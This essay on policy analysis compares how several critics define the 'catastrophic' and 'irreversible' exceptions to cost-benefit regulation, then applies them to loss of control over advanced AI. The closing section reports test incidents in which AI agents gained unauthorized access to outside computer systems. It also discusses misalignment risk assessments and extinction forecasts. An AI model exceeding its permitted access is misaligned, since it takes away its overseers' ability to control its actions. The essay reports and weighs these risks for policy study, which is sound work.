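Critics who agree about how likely a disaster is may still disagree about whether it is bad enough to justify extra caution. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein counts a harm as catastrophic if it would kill at least hundreds of thousands of people. He notes that Posner's definition is narrower because it concerns the survival of the human race.

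The table applies each critic's threshold of severity to four disasters, leaving aside the critic's other conditions.

| Critic | Threshold | 2004 tsunami (300,000 deaths) | 1918–19 influenza (20–40 million) | 2 km asteroid (1.5 billion) | 10 km asteroid (most or all people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein, 2006 | Hundreds of thousands of deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thierer | "Catastrophic," with no figure | Unclear | Probably | Yes | Yes |
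| Posner, 2005 talk | Very large parts of the world's population | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Wildavsky and Weiner | Society could not recover | No | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Wiener | End of civilization or of all life | No | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Posner, 2004 book | End of humanity or of all life | No | No | No | Yes |

Graham and Goklany set no threshold.

### Between Sunstein's threshold and Posner's

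Bostrom and Cirkovic list disasters that killed more than 10 million people, including the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion in China and both world wars. Sunstein would count all of these as catastrophes, but Posner would count none of them because humanity survived. Sunstein's own example of 200 million deaths also meets his threshold but not Posner's.

Parson says the threshold in Posner's book includes disasters that some people might survive but that would end advanced civilization. Posner also defines a catastrophe as a tragic and usually sudden event that produces "utter overthrow or ruin," according to The New York Review of Books' *Some say the world will end in fire*. That definition could cover the fall of a single country.

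Sunstein sets his threshold as a number of deaths, while Posner, in a 2005 talk, set his as a share of the world's population. The influenza of 1918–19 killed between 1 and 2 percent of the people then alive, which today would be roughly 90 million to 180 million deaths. Sunstein's threshold becomes easier to meet as the population grows, and 300,000 deaths are now about 0.004 percent of humanity.

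The threshold's importance depends on what the critic uses it for. Regulators who rely on expected value don't need a threshold, because they count small and large harms in the same way. Posner, for instance, also applies cost-benefit analysis to the flooding of New Orleans in his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book.

Sunstein uses the threshold to decide which harms qualify for a premium or for maximin. A low threshold causes few problems for the premium, which can rise gradually with the number of deaths. It causes more for maximin, because many hazards with unknown odds could conceivably kill 300,000 people and no government could afford to eliminate them all.

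The best argument for a threshold as high as Posner's is that extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. If only people now alive count, killing all eight billion is about 1 percent worse than killing 99 percent of them. Bostrom and Cirkovic observe that how much worse an existential catastrophe would be depends heavily on how much weight we give future people.

Counting deaths also misses disasters that leave people alive. Bostrom and Cirkovic include among existential risks anything that would permanently and drastically reduce the quality of life. A worldwide tyranny that never ended would be a disaster largely because it was permanent. But it might kill fewer people than the 2004 tsunami and pose no threat to human survival, in which case it would meet neither Sunstein's threshold nor Posner's strict one.

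### The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) explains his separate rule for permanent harm, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this rule, regulators who face an irreversible loss but are unsure of its likelihood, size or timing should be willing to pay something to keep their choices open. He contrasts this attitude, "act, then learn," with the more tempting "wait and learn."

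The payment buys option value, which Posner and Graham also consider. Sunstein compares it to buying land whose gold is too expensive to mine. The owner may never mine the gold, but can if extraction becomes cheaper.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied this reasoning to the environment in 1974. In their example, a government must decide whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, and does not yet know what each choice will be worth. It can still allow logging later if it preserves the forest now, but it cannot bring the old trees back once they are cut. Arrow and Fisher conclude that the government should adjust the expected benefits of logging to reflect the loss of the option to preserve the forest.

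Fisher later stated three conditions for this extra value. Decision-makers must be uncertain about future costs and benefits, they must have some prospect of learning more, and at least one choice must be irreversible.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose the redwoods would bring in $100 million as timber, whether loggers cut them this year or next. The standing forest is worth either $20 million or $160 million, with equal probability, and a one-year survey will show which.

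If the government had to make a final decision today, it should allow logging, because the timber would sell for $100 million and the standing forest is worth only $90 million on average. If it waits for the survey, there is a 50 percent chance that it will keep a forest worth $160 million and a 50 percent chance that it will sell the timber. Waiting is therefore worth $130 million on average, $30 million more than logging at once, and the government should be willing to pay up to that difference for the delay, for instance by compensating the loggers.

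At 3 percent annual interest, the gain falls to about $26 million, and it would disappear if the survey took ten years.

The gain also depends on learning something. If the government learned nothing from the survey, it would again be comparing $100 million with $90 million, and it should allow logging even though logging is irreversible. Option value therefore gives little support to precautions against a catastrophe that nobody can learn about in time. The case for caution must then rest on the expected loss, a premium or maximin.

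### Three meanings of "irreversible"

Taken literally, every act is irreversible, because nobody can go back in time. In one of Sunstein's examples, Jones plays tennis instead of working and can never recover the afternoon. Writers who worry about irreversible harm usually mean something narrower:

- Very serious. Permanence makes a bad harm worse. If air pollution kills 200 people, the harm is greater than if it makes them ill, partly because sick people can recover.
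- Impossible to undo. Nobody can restore what is gone, whether or not it matters much. The loss of a wisdom tooth qualifies.
- Costly to undo. People could restore what they lost, but only at a high price. A cleared forest may grow back with enough time and money.

If "irreversible" just means very serious, Sunstein's principle for irreversible harm becomes part of his principle for catastrophe, or of a broader one for significant harm. If it means impossible to undo, the principle covers too much. American courts deal with this by requiring plaintiffs to show that the likely harm is serious as well as irreparable before a judge issues a preliminary injunction, which stops an activity while a case is pending.

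Harms vary in how much they cost to undo, and the value of waiting changes with that cost. Suppose the government could fully restore the redwood forest after logging. It would sell the timber now and pay for restoration only if the survey showed that the forest was worth $160 million.

| Cost of full restoration | Average value of logging now | Average value of waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
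| $100 million | $130 million | $130 million | None |
| $120 million | $120 million | $130 million | $10 million |
| $140 million | $110 million | $130 million | $20 million |
| $160 million or more | $100 million | $130 million | $30 million |

Once restoring the forest costs as much as the forest is worth, the government has no reason to pay for it, so the loss is as permanent as if restoration were impossible.

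Sunstein also takes from environmental ethics the idea that some losses are irreversible because nothing can replace what is gone. An artificial watercourse is a poor substitute for a wild river, even if it looks the same, because people value the river partly for its history. The river's value is still finite, since people will pay only so much to protect it. Sunstein thinks this idea best fits the extinction of species, while option value fits climate change. He admits that the idea is hard to put into practice, and it doesn't specify how much a regulator should spend.

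### Money sunk in precautions

Economists also call an investment irreversible if the investor cannot get the money back. A power company, for example, cannot recover the full cost of a plant that turns out to be unnecessary. Sunstein points out that many precautions are investments of this kind, so regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility." Under his principle, whether regulators should act early or wait depends on the size and likelihood of the losses on each side.

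Posner's climate example shows how sunk costs can favor waiting. Waiting ten years to learn whether $500 billion in emission controls is necessary saves $150 billion on average, before discounting.

That saving assumes governments can still prevent the $1 trillion loss after ten years. But if warming is going to cause the loss, there may be some chance that the loss will become unavoidable while governments wait. If that chance is above about 43 percent, imposing the controls immediately is cheaper.

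Sunstein thinks Posner neglects the irreversible costs of cutting emissions when he argues for early action. This criticism is only partly fair, because Posner does count the money that waiting might save in his calculation. Sunstein also agrees with Posner's conclusion, because he believes the irreversible losses from climate change justify investing more in reducing emissions, even though nobody can recover the money.

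Sometimes either choice could cause irreversible environmental harm. Some American appeals courts used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable and favored injunctions to stop it, except when the injunction itself would do irreparable harm. For example, a court would not close a logging road if closing it kept workers from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through national forests. The Supreme Court rejected the presumption in 1987 and told judges to weigh the harms in each case.

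Projects can also become hard to reverse for psychological reasons. American law requires federal officials to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. In 1989 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that skipping the study creates a risk of irreparable harm, because officials rarely want to tear down something they have nearly finished. The same reluctance could keep an expensive precaution in place after research had shown it was unnecessary.

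The economist Thomas Schelling gives a more general reason to wait. He argues that future generations will almost certainly be richer, so it makes no sense for poorer people today to pay for their problems. Sunstein adds that future generations will also know more. But as Posner writes in Bostrom and Cirkovic, a major catastrophe could leave future generations poorer than people are now. Schelling's argument is therefore weakest for the dangers the catastrophe exceptions are meant to cover.

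### Requiring one condition or both

A rule that applies to "catastrophic or irreversible" harm covers both a recoverable pandemic and the loss of a single species, but a rule that applies only to "catastrophic and irreversible" harm covers neither. The pandemic is catastrophic but reversible, while the loss of the species is irreversible but not catastrophic.

| Harm | Catastrophic? | Irreversible? | "Or" rule | "And" rule |
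|---|---|---|---|---|
| A repeat of the 1918–19 influenza | Yes for Sunstein, no for Posner's book | Not for society as a whole | Covered, on Sunstein's threshold | Excluded |
| Extinction of one obscure beetle | No | Yes | Covered | Excluded |
| Human extinction | Yes | Yes | Covered | Covered |

Under the "and" rule, the pandemic would not justify extra caution because the survivors would eventually rebuild. That seems odd for such a large disaster. If it killed 30 million people, the loss at $6 million per life would be $180 trillion, more than the whole world produces in a year. The result also depends on whose loss has to be irreversible. Because death is permanent, a critic who considered the victims' loss rather than society's could say that the pandemic met both conditions.

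The "or" rule works less well in the case of the beetle. Suppose 100 million households would each pay $2 to preserve it. Its loss would then count as $200 million, so a $1 billion precaution would cost far too much. Under an "or" rule with no limit on cost, a government might have to pay the $1 billion anyway. Sunstein avoids this because his principle for irreversible harm requires the harm to be serious and the price of the option to be reasonable. Together, his two principles work like an "or" rule with a limit on cost.

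Most of the other critics effectively require the harm to be both severe and permanent. Posner's strict threshold is extinction, which is permanent by definition, and Parson reports that Posner sets aside natural pandemics and the loss of biodiversity as too small. Wiener's exception also leaves out the influenza and the beetle, because people would survive them and could learn from them. Thierer requires a harm to have several features at once, including being irreversible and catastrophic.

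Critics apply their ordinary rule to any harm that falls outside the exception. Posner and Wiener would weigh costs and benefits, which could still justify spending a great deal to prevent a pandemic. If a new technology could start a pandemic that killed 30 million people but left society able to recover, Thierer's default in favor of innovation would probably let its developers go ahead.

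## Whether the exception survives the critics' own objection

Sunstein rejected the strong precautionary principle because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle forbids them all. The same argument could apply to the catastrophe exceptions. If a precaution might itself cause a catastrophe, or prevent an enormous benefit, a call for extra caution may give regulators no more direction than the strong principle did.

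Critics who try to avoid this problem can run into one of two others. An exception without conditions may cover almost every technology, since almost any technology has an imaginable worst case, while an exception with strict conditions on cost may add nothing to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

### A catastrophe on each side

Suppose a government can approve a pandemic vaccine now or test it for another year. If it approves the vaccine now, an undetected flaw might kill 400,000 people. If it waits, the disease might kill 500,000 people whom the vaccine would have saved. Nobody knows the odds of either outcome. Both would be catastrophes by Sunstein's threshold of hundreds of thousands of deaths, so a rule against risking any catastrophe would forbid both choices.

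Under maximin, the government should approve the vaccine, because 400,000 deaths are fewer than 500,000. But raising the 400,000 estimate by a third would reverse that answer, and maximin ignores everything else the government knows. Sunstein's 2024 version avoids this by recommending maximin mainly when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's. That condition isn't met here, so the government has to rely on whatever evidence it has about the odds.

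A higher threshold also helps the exception survive the objection. Posner's strict definition and Wiener's exception cover only threats to humanity or civilization, and neither choice about the vaccine poses such a threat. Few precautions could end civilization, so these critics will seldom have to choose between two possible catastrophes. When they do, as with Wiener's example of cooling the planet artificially, they have to compare the two dangers.

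### An imaginable worst case for almost everything

In *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios* (2020), the law professor Arden Rowell gives many examples of technologies with extreme worst cases. Hackers might attack an entire network of self-driving cars, and mosquitoes engineered to stop malaria might damage ecosystems that depend on mosquitoes for food. Tiny self-replicating machines might consume all life on Earth and turn it into "gray goo."

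A high threshold of severity doesn't exclude such scenarios, because anyone can imagine a worse one. Gray goo would meet even Posner's strictest definition of catastrophe, but the evidence counts against it. Eric Drexler, who coined the term, later co-wrote a paper arguing that the scenario was unlikely and that restrictions on self-replicating machines could limit the danger.

US federal rules once required agencies to include a worst-case analysis in an environmental study if they could not obtain important information about possible harm. In 1983 a federal appeals court held that an agency had to do the analysis even if the worst case was remote. The White House Council on Environmental Quality dropped the requirement in 1986, complaining that it led to "endless hypothesis and speculation." Agencies still had to discuss severe harms that were remote, but only if credible scientific evidence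 supported them.

The critics' exceptions need a similar filter. Gardiner supplies one for maximin by requiring a realistic threat, and Graham supplies one for ordinary precautions by requiring plausible evidence.

### What the cost conditions leave

The law professor Noah Sachs argues in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011) that Sunstein's exception is too narrow. He quotes a passage from *Laws of Fear* in which Sunstein would act on catastrophic worst cases only if the costs "are not huge" and the spending does not divert resources from more pressing problems. Sunstein's formal statement of the Anti-Catastrophe Principle in the same book has no such limits. Sachs objects that with those limits the exception would rarely apply, because catastrophic dangers such as global warming are almost always expensive to reduce.

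An exception adds something to cost-benefit analysis only if it sometimes changes a decision. Sunstein's expected-value version changes nothing for an agency that already does the calculation properly. His premium version can change a decision, but only within limits. In his example, the expected loss is $1.2 billion. If society were willing to pay double that, the premium would change the decision only for precautions costing between $1.2 billion and $2.4 billion.

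Maximin has a clearer role, because it supplies an answer when cost-benefit analysis has no probabilities to use. Sachs objects that Sunstein accepts this answer only when the precaution is fairly cheap. That does limit maximin, but it still applies to many decisions, such as whether to spend $2 billion on safety equipment against a danger of unknown size.

Thierer's exception, by contrast, supports fewer precautions than cost-benefit analysis would. He weighs the costs and benefits of precautions only for dangers that meet his conditions, and generally rejects precautions against any others. His exception could therefore rule out a cheap measure against an unlikely catastrophe.

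### Several catastrophes at once

A government can also go wrong by applying an exception correctly to one danger after another. In a 2014 paper, the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck show that each of several catastrophes may be worth averting on its own even when averting all of them would be a mistake.

In Martin and Pindyck's main model, catastrophes occur at random and permanently reduce what people can consume. They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe as the largest share of consumption that society would give up forever to avert it, and the cost as the permanent tax on consumption that would pay for the precaution. If there is only one catastrophe, society should avert it whenever the benefit exceeds the cost.

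Suppose instead that society faces five independent and equally bad catastrophes. It would give up 20 percent of its consumption to eliminate any one of them while the others remain, and eliminating one costs only 15 percent. Each precaution therefore passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

Averting one catastrophe for free would be as good as a 25 percent rise in consumption, because giving up 20 percent of 125 brings society back to 100. At a moderate level of risk aversion (a coefficient of 2 in the model), these gains add up, so averting two for free would be as good as a 50 percent rise. The costs multiply, because each new tax takes 15 percent of what the earlier ones left. Paying to avert two catastrophes leaves 72.25 percent of consumption, and 1.5 times that is about 108.4 percent, a net gain of about 8.4 percent.

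| Catastrophes averted | Value of the added safety, as a rise in consumption | Consumption left after the taxes | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 85% | Gain of 6.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 72% | Gain of 8.4% |
| 3 | 75% | 61% | Gain of 7.5% |
| 4 | 100% | 52% | Gain of 4.4% |
| 5 | 125% | 44% | Loss of 0.2% |

Society does best by averting any two of the five catastrophes. Averting all five is slightly worse than averting none. The taxes that fund the first few efforts leave people poorer, so another tax hurts them more, and the remaining catastrophes have less consumption to destroy.

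Martin and Pindyck give an example with two unequal catastrophes and greater risk aversion. Averting the worse one costs 20 percent of consumption and is worth 60 percent, while averting the other costs 10 percent and is worth 20 percent. Once society has averted the worse one, averting the other is worth only 4.3 percent of the remaining consumption, so it is no longer worth the 10 percent cost.

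A government also can't always start with the best precaution and work down the list. In another of their examples, society faces three catastrophes. If it can avert only one, averting the first is best, but the best policy overall is to avert only the second and third.

These effects are negligible for a few small precautions but become significant when there are many. Suppose society faces 100 small catastrophes, and averting each one is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, society should avert about 17 of them, for a gain equal to about 4 percent of consumption. If it averted all 100, only 22 percent of consumption would be left after taxes. Even with the added safety, people would be as badly off as if they had lost a third of their consumption.

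This makes a broad exception much more dangerous. If almost every technology has a qualifying worst case, a government that approves each worthwhile precaution separately may impoverish society. Posner's method has the same weakness because he also evaluates catastrophes one at a time. An exception that covers only a few dangers largely avoids the problem, as long as the precautions are cheap.

The model fits disasters that leave the survivors poorer. Other dangers then usually make it more valuable to avert each disaster, because a further loss hurts a poorer society more. With extinction, as Dethier points out, other dangers can make it less valuable to avert each one, because another may destroy civilization anyway.

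### Best cases

Rowell thinks regulators pay increasing attention to catastrophes but systematically neglect "wonders," her term for enormous benefits such as a cure for cancer or the end of mosquito-borne disease. In expected-value terms, preventing a pandemic that would kill five million people is no better than curing a disease that would kill five million.

She finds the imbalance in official practice. The rules on worst-case analysis never required agencies to describe the best case. From 2010 to 2017, American agencies had to use official estimates of the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide. These included a figure for unusually severe damage, at the 95th percentile, but none for unusually mild damage, at the 5th.

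Rowell describes a "Wonderful Benefit Proactive Principle" to show that the argument for Sunstein's exception works in both directions. Under this principle, society should act to promote possible wonderful outcomes, just as Sunstein thinks it should take precautions against possible catastrophes. She doesn't fully endorse the principle and says its desirability needs more study.

If a government adopted both maximin and maximax, the two principles would often conflict. For a technology that might cure malaria or ruin ecosystems, with unknown odds of each, maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcomes, favors a ban, and maximax, which ranks them by their best, favors release. Giving both principles equal priority would bring back the paralysis that Sunstein found in the strong precautionary principle.

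A government could avoid the objection by guarding against catastrophes and ignoring wonders, but Rowell points out that this builds loss aversion into policy. People tend to demand a potential gain about twice as large as the potential loss before they consider a gamble fair. Rowell leaves open whether governments should respect that preference or correct for it.

A better reason to treat losses and forgone gains differently is that society can often have a postponed benefit later, whereas extinction is permanent. But people can die during the delay, and it makes no difference to them whether their deaths are called losses or forgone gains. If a new medicine would save five million lives a year, 15 million people would die because of a three-year delay, many more than Sunstein's threshold for a catastrophe.

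The case for delay is stronger when the risk is extinction. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the three-year delay would on average save more lives than it lost if it removed a chance of extinction greater than about one in 530. A critic who makes an exception only for extinction can therefore accept Rowell's point and still favor caution, but only with some idea of the odds.

Farber's weighted average of the worst and best plausible outcomes can account for best cases without using probabilities. Suppose a technology might cause a $1,000 trillion loss or a $100 trillion gain, and a ban would produce neither. Regulators using this average would ban the technology if they gave the worst case a weight above about 9 percent. If the best case were only a $1 trillion gain, a weight above 0.1 percent would be enough.

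Sunstein's later conditions for using maximin are less precise than Farber's rule but have a similar effect, because he is reluctant to use maximin when it would mean giving up extremely large gains.

### The defenders of precaution

Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that the critics needed an exception only because they misdescribed the rule. Under Sachs's definition of the strong principle, regulation presumptively applies to an activity that poses a serious threat, even if scientists don't fully understand the threat, and the activity's proponent has the burden of overcoming that presumption. A legislature decides how safe the activity must be, and could even let a company meet the burden by showing that the benefits exceed the costs.

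Sachs says Sunstein attacks a straw man, a rule that requires regulation of any possible risk even on speculative evidence and at high cost. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, written during the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, similarly calls the version that critics attack "a dumb principle that no one would argue for."

The Seas at Risk declaration comes close to Sunstein's version of the precautionary principle. So does the 2002 Senate testimony of Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, who wanted to stop activities that risked significant damage until evidence showed that the damage would not occur. Sachs considers both statements obscure and says they have had little influence on American law. He is right that refuting them does not refute the laws that governments use.

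Sachs's best examples are laws that require permission in advance. The United States prohibits the sale of a new drug until its manufacturer shows that it is safe and effective, and still has a very innovative drug industry. Every state also requires doctors to have licenses, which limits their supply, and when Sachs wrote, 65 million Americans lived in areas with too few health professionals. Legislators faced risks to life with or without these laws, but that did not paralyze them.

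Sunstein could reply that the legislators must have judged untrained surgeons more dangerous than a shortage of trained ones, since the precautionary principle didn't settle the choice. This is the kind of weighing he recommends. Sachs accepts that legislators should consider such tradeoffs, but doubts that they can calculate them before passing a law.

He also argues that cost-benefit analysis can itself cause paralysis. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the Environmental Protection Agency to compare any restriction on a chemical with less burdensome alternatives. In 1991 a court struck down the agency's ban on most uses of asbestos, partly because the agency had not analyzed enough alternatives. Twenty years later, the agency had not used that part of the law to restrict any other chemical already on the market.

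Sachs's proposal also specifies who has to produce the evidence, which the critics' exceptions mostly leave out. When the odds of a catastrophe are unknown, a company has little reason to study the danger if the government must show that it is realistic. If the company must show that its product is acceptably safe, it has to do the research before it can sell the product. Putting the burden on companies would make the exceptions easier to apply, but no company could show that an unprecedented catastrophe was impossible, so someone would still have to decide how much doubt to tolerate.

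Mandel and Gathii (2006), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis versus the Precautionary Principle*, concede more to Sunstein. They think his criticism of the principle has merit, but that his own proposals neither solve the problems of cost-benefit analysis nor give social values a proper place in decisions. They recommend reformulating the principle to withstand his criticism.

The law professor Kysar, in *It Might Have Been*, considers it trivial to point out that precautions have opportunity costs, because no serious defender of the principle disagrees. Kysar thinks the principle deals with those costs better than cost-benefit analysis does, through deliberation and moral reflection. In *Ecologic*, Kysar proposes assurance bonds for nanotechnology, whose risks and benefits are both very uncertain. A company would have to put up money in advance against possible harm, which would let useful work continue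 while making the company take the danger seriously. Bonds are less suitable for extinction risks, because no company could put up enough money and nobody would be left to collect it.

In a review in The New Atlantis (2011), a critic answers Kysar, who had blamed cost-benefit analysis for the failure of levees built by the Army Corps of Engineers. The critic suggests that the Corps may simply have done the analysis badly, and sees no reason why such an analysis cannot allow for remaining uncertainty. If the hurricane data were poor, the critic argues, the Corps should have taken that into account. This is a fair defense of the method against one bad result, but an analyst who allows for unknown odds still needs a rule for doing so, such as Farber's weight or Sunstein's maximin.

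The Center for Progressive Reform answers the paralysis objection more directly by pointing out that the dangers on each side are often unequal. A walker who sees possible quicksand can go around it, and a country can save energy instead of drilling for more oil. Sunstein has accepted since 2002 that such differences matter. But defenders who rely on these differences are also comparing the risks of each option, so they disagree with him mainly about how to compare those risks and who should bear the burden of proof.

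### Which exceptions withstand the objection

The table shows how each exception avoids paralysis and what it gives up to do so.

| Exception | If either choice could cause a catastrophe | What it adds to cost-benefit analysis | Price in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein, expected value | Compares the expected losses | Nothing, if agencies do the analysis properly | Needs at least rough odds |
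| Sunstein, premium | Compares the losses with a premium on each | Some extra spending | Needs rough odds and a figure for the premium |
| Sunstein, maximin in 2005 | Picks the less terrible worst case, however small the difference | An answer when the odds are unknown | Very broad, with no stated limit on lost benefits |
| Sunstein, maximin in 2024 | Applies mainly if one worst case is much worse | An answer when the odds are unknown | Weak where caution would forfeit huge gains |
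| Posner | Compares the expected losses | A way to test existing budgets | Needs some evidence about the odds |
| Wiener | Compares the risks and looks for an option that reduces both | A reason to act before any harm occurs | Covers only threats to civilization or all life |
| Thierer | Weighs costs and benefits if his conditions are met | Nothing, and it blocks some worthwhile precautions | Excludes most catastrophes |

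The 2005 version of maximin is the most vulnerable to the critics' own objection. It covers any catastrophe with unknown odds, so without a requirement for evidence it would apply to almost every new technology, and a government that followed it case by case could spend far too much.

Of the exceptions that still add something to cost-benefit analysis, Sunstein's 2024 version and Wiener's hold up best. Sunstein's can guide a regulator who has no odds to work with, provided there is some evidence of a real danger, one worst case is much worse than the other, and the precaution doesn't sacrifice too much. Wiener's gives regulators a strong reason to act early against a threat to civilization, but they still have to weigh the risks to decide how much to do. A regulator can't use either exception to decide whether to give up an enormous benefit to avoid a catastrophe of unknown probability.

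## Which formulations reach advanced AI

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reframing AI loss of control* that academics, AI companies and governments now widely discuss the danger that people will lose control of AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and others, which is the main official assessment of AI's dangers. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the report describes loss of control as a situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control could be expensive or even impossible.

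The critics' exceptions matter for AI because, in the worst case, systems that people have lost control of could kill a large part of humanity or everyone, though people could also lose control of a system without anyone dying. Whether the worst case qualifies depends on the wording of each exception, the current evidence, and the precaution a government is considering.

### What experts forecast

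In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records at prediction). It asked them to estimate the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of humanity died within five years. The table shows the experts' median answers, from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

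| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The chance that uncontrolled AI will kill everyone should be lower than these figures, though nobody knows by how much. The question covered any catastrophe that AI directly caused on the scale of killing 10 percent of humanity, which is 820 million people and far short of extinction.

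Other estimates vary widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high figures, and an analyst who weighted every answer equally would use it. People attending a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5 percent before it began, but such an audience is probably more worried than most.

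*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual experts' estimates of the risk from AI, which range from effectively zero to 99.9 percent. The estimates are hard to compare because many have no time limit, and some refer to extinction while others refer to a permanent loss of power. In September 2026 a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent, according to CBS News (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Tom's Hardware reported that the estimate covers the next ten years (*More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*).

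Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes critics who object that this preoccupation with speculative scenarios distracts society from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. Much like Goklany's ranking of threats, their objection is about what deserves attention first. It doesn't show that catastrophe is less likely than the experts think.

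### What tests of current systems show

These forecasts are mostly about systems that do not exist yet. For current systems, the best evidence comes from the companies that build them and from a few outside reviewers, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a fairly brief review for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

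This is reassuring about the models of mid-2026 but not about their successors. If a model is safe only because it is too weak to do great harm, a stronger one may not be.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that models are quickly getting better at the skills used in AI research, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure. AI that speeds up its own development would leave people less time to notice problems. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in mid-July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, quotes a later filing in which Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition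 of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August, according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

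Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic shared a great deal of private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about it. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that pre-release test results do not always predict a system's real-world behavior.

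In several real incidents, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four of them, in which a configuration error had connected the company's models to the internet. The incidents are good evidence that agents can exceed the limits people set for them, but much weaker evidence that an agent could kill large numbers of people.

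### Applying the conditions

The table applies each exception to the loss of control over advanced AI, with human extinction as the worst case. If a critic doesn't set a condition, the table counts it as met. The last column assumes the precaution is a long halt in development, since cheaper measures such as outside testing would satisfy every critic's condition on cost. Goklany ranks threats instead of making an exception, so in his row "met" means the criterion favors putting AI first.

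| Formulation | Probability and timing | Knowledge | Severity | Irreversibility | Cost of a long halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein, expected value or premium | Met | Disputed | Met | Met | Disputed |
| Sunstein, maximin in 2005 | Met | Disputed | Met | Met | Met |
| Sunstein, maximin in 2024 | Met | Disputed | Met | Met | Disputed |
| Sunstein, irreversible harm | Met | Disputed | Met | Met | Disputed |
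| Posner, 2004 book | Met | Disputed | Met | Met | Disputed |
| Graham | Met | Disputed | Met | Met | Disputed |
| Wiener | Met | Met | Met | Disputed | Disputed |
| Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978 | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Wildavsky, 1988 | Met | Disputed | Met | Met | Disputed |
| Goklany | Disputed | Disputed | Met | Met | Disputed |
| Thierer, 2016 main sentence | Disputed | Met | Met | Met | Disputed |
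| Thierer, with "highly probable" | Not met | Not met | Met | Met | Disputed |

The entries in the severity column are all the same only because the worst case is extinction. If uncontrolled AI killed 820 million people and the rest recovered, the harm would still be thousands of times Sunstein's threshold. It would not meet Posner's strict definition, and it would meet Wiener's only if civilization collapsed.

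Whether Sunstein's and Posner's exceptions cover advanced AI depends on whether expert forecasts count as probabilities. The median forecasts for 2100 range from 2 to 10 percent, but individual estimates span almost the whole range from 0 to 100 percent, and nobody can check them against a record of past AI catastrophes. Sunstein doubts that such numbers have any basis.

Sunstein's choice of rule depends on whether forecasts of AI catastrophe count as knowledge of its probability. If they do, regulators can use expected value. If they don't, regulators can use maximin. AI therefore meets the knowledge condition of one rule or the other, although the two may recommend very different amounts of caution. Posner has no alternative like maximin, so he would need evidence that catastrophe is likely enough for a precaution to break even.

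Graham asks for plausible evidence of the hazard. The incidents of 2026 and Anthropic's doubts about its own tests provide some, but the steps from an agent exceeding its limits to everyone dying remain hypothetical. Wildavsky's 1988 test is harder to pass because people must also know how to prevent the harm. Companies have some methods for controlling AI agents, but it is unclear whether they will work on much more capable agents.

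Sunstein's principle for irreversible harm applies only if we can expect to learn more in time to use the knowledge. AI safety research offers that prospect, but Kinniment and colleagues found that capabilities are getting harder to measure, which suggests that we may not learn fast enough.

**Irreversibility.** Extinction is permanent, so only Wiener's cell is in dispute. His exception covers catastrophes that people cannot learn from, but AI may well cause smaller accidents first. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62 percent, many times the chance of a global catastrophe in either scenario.

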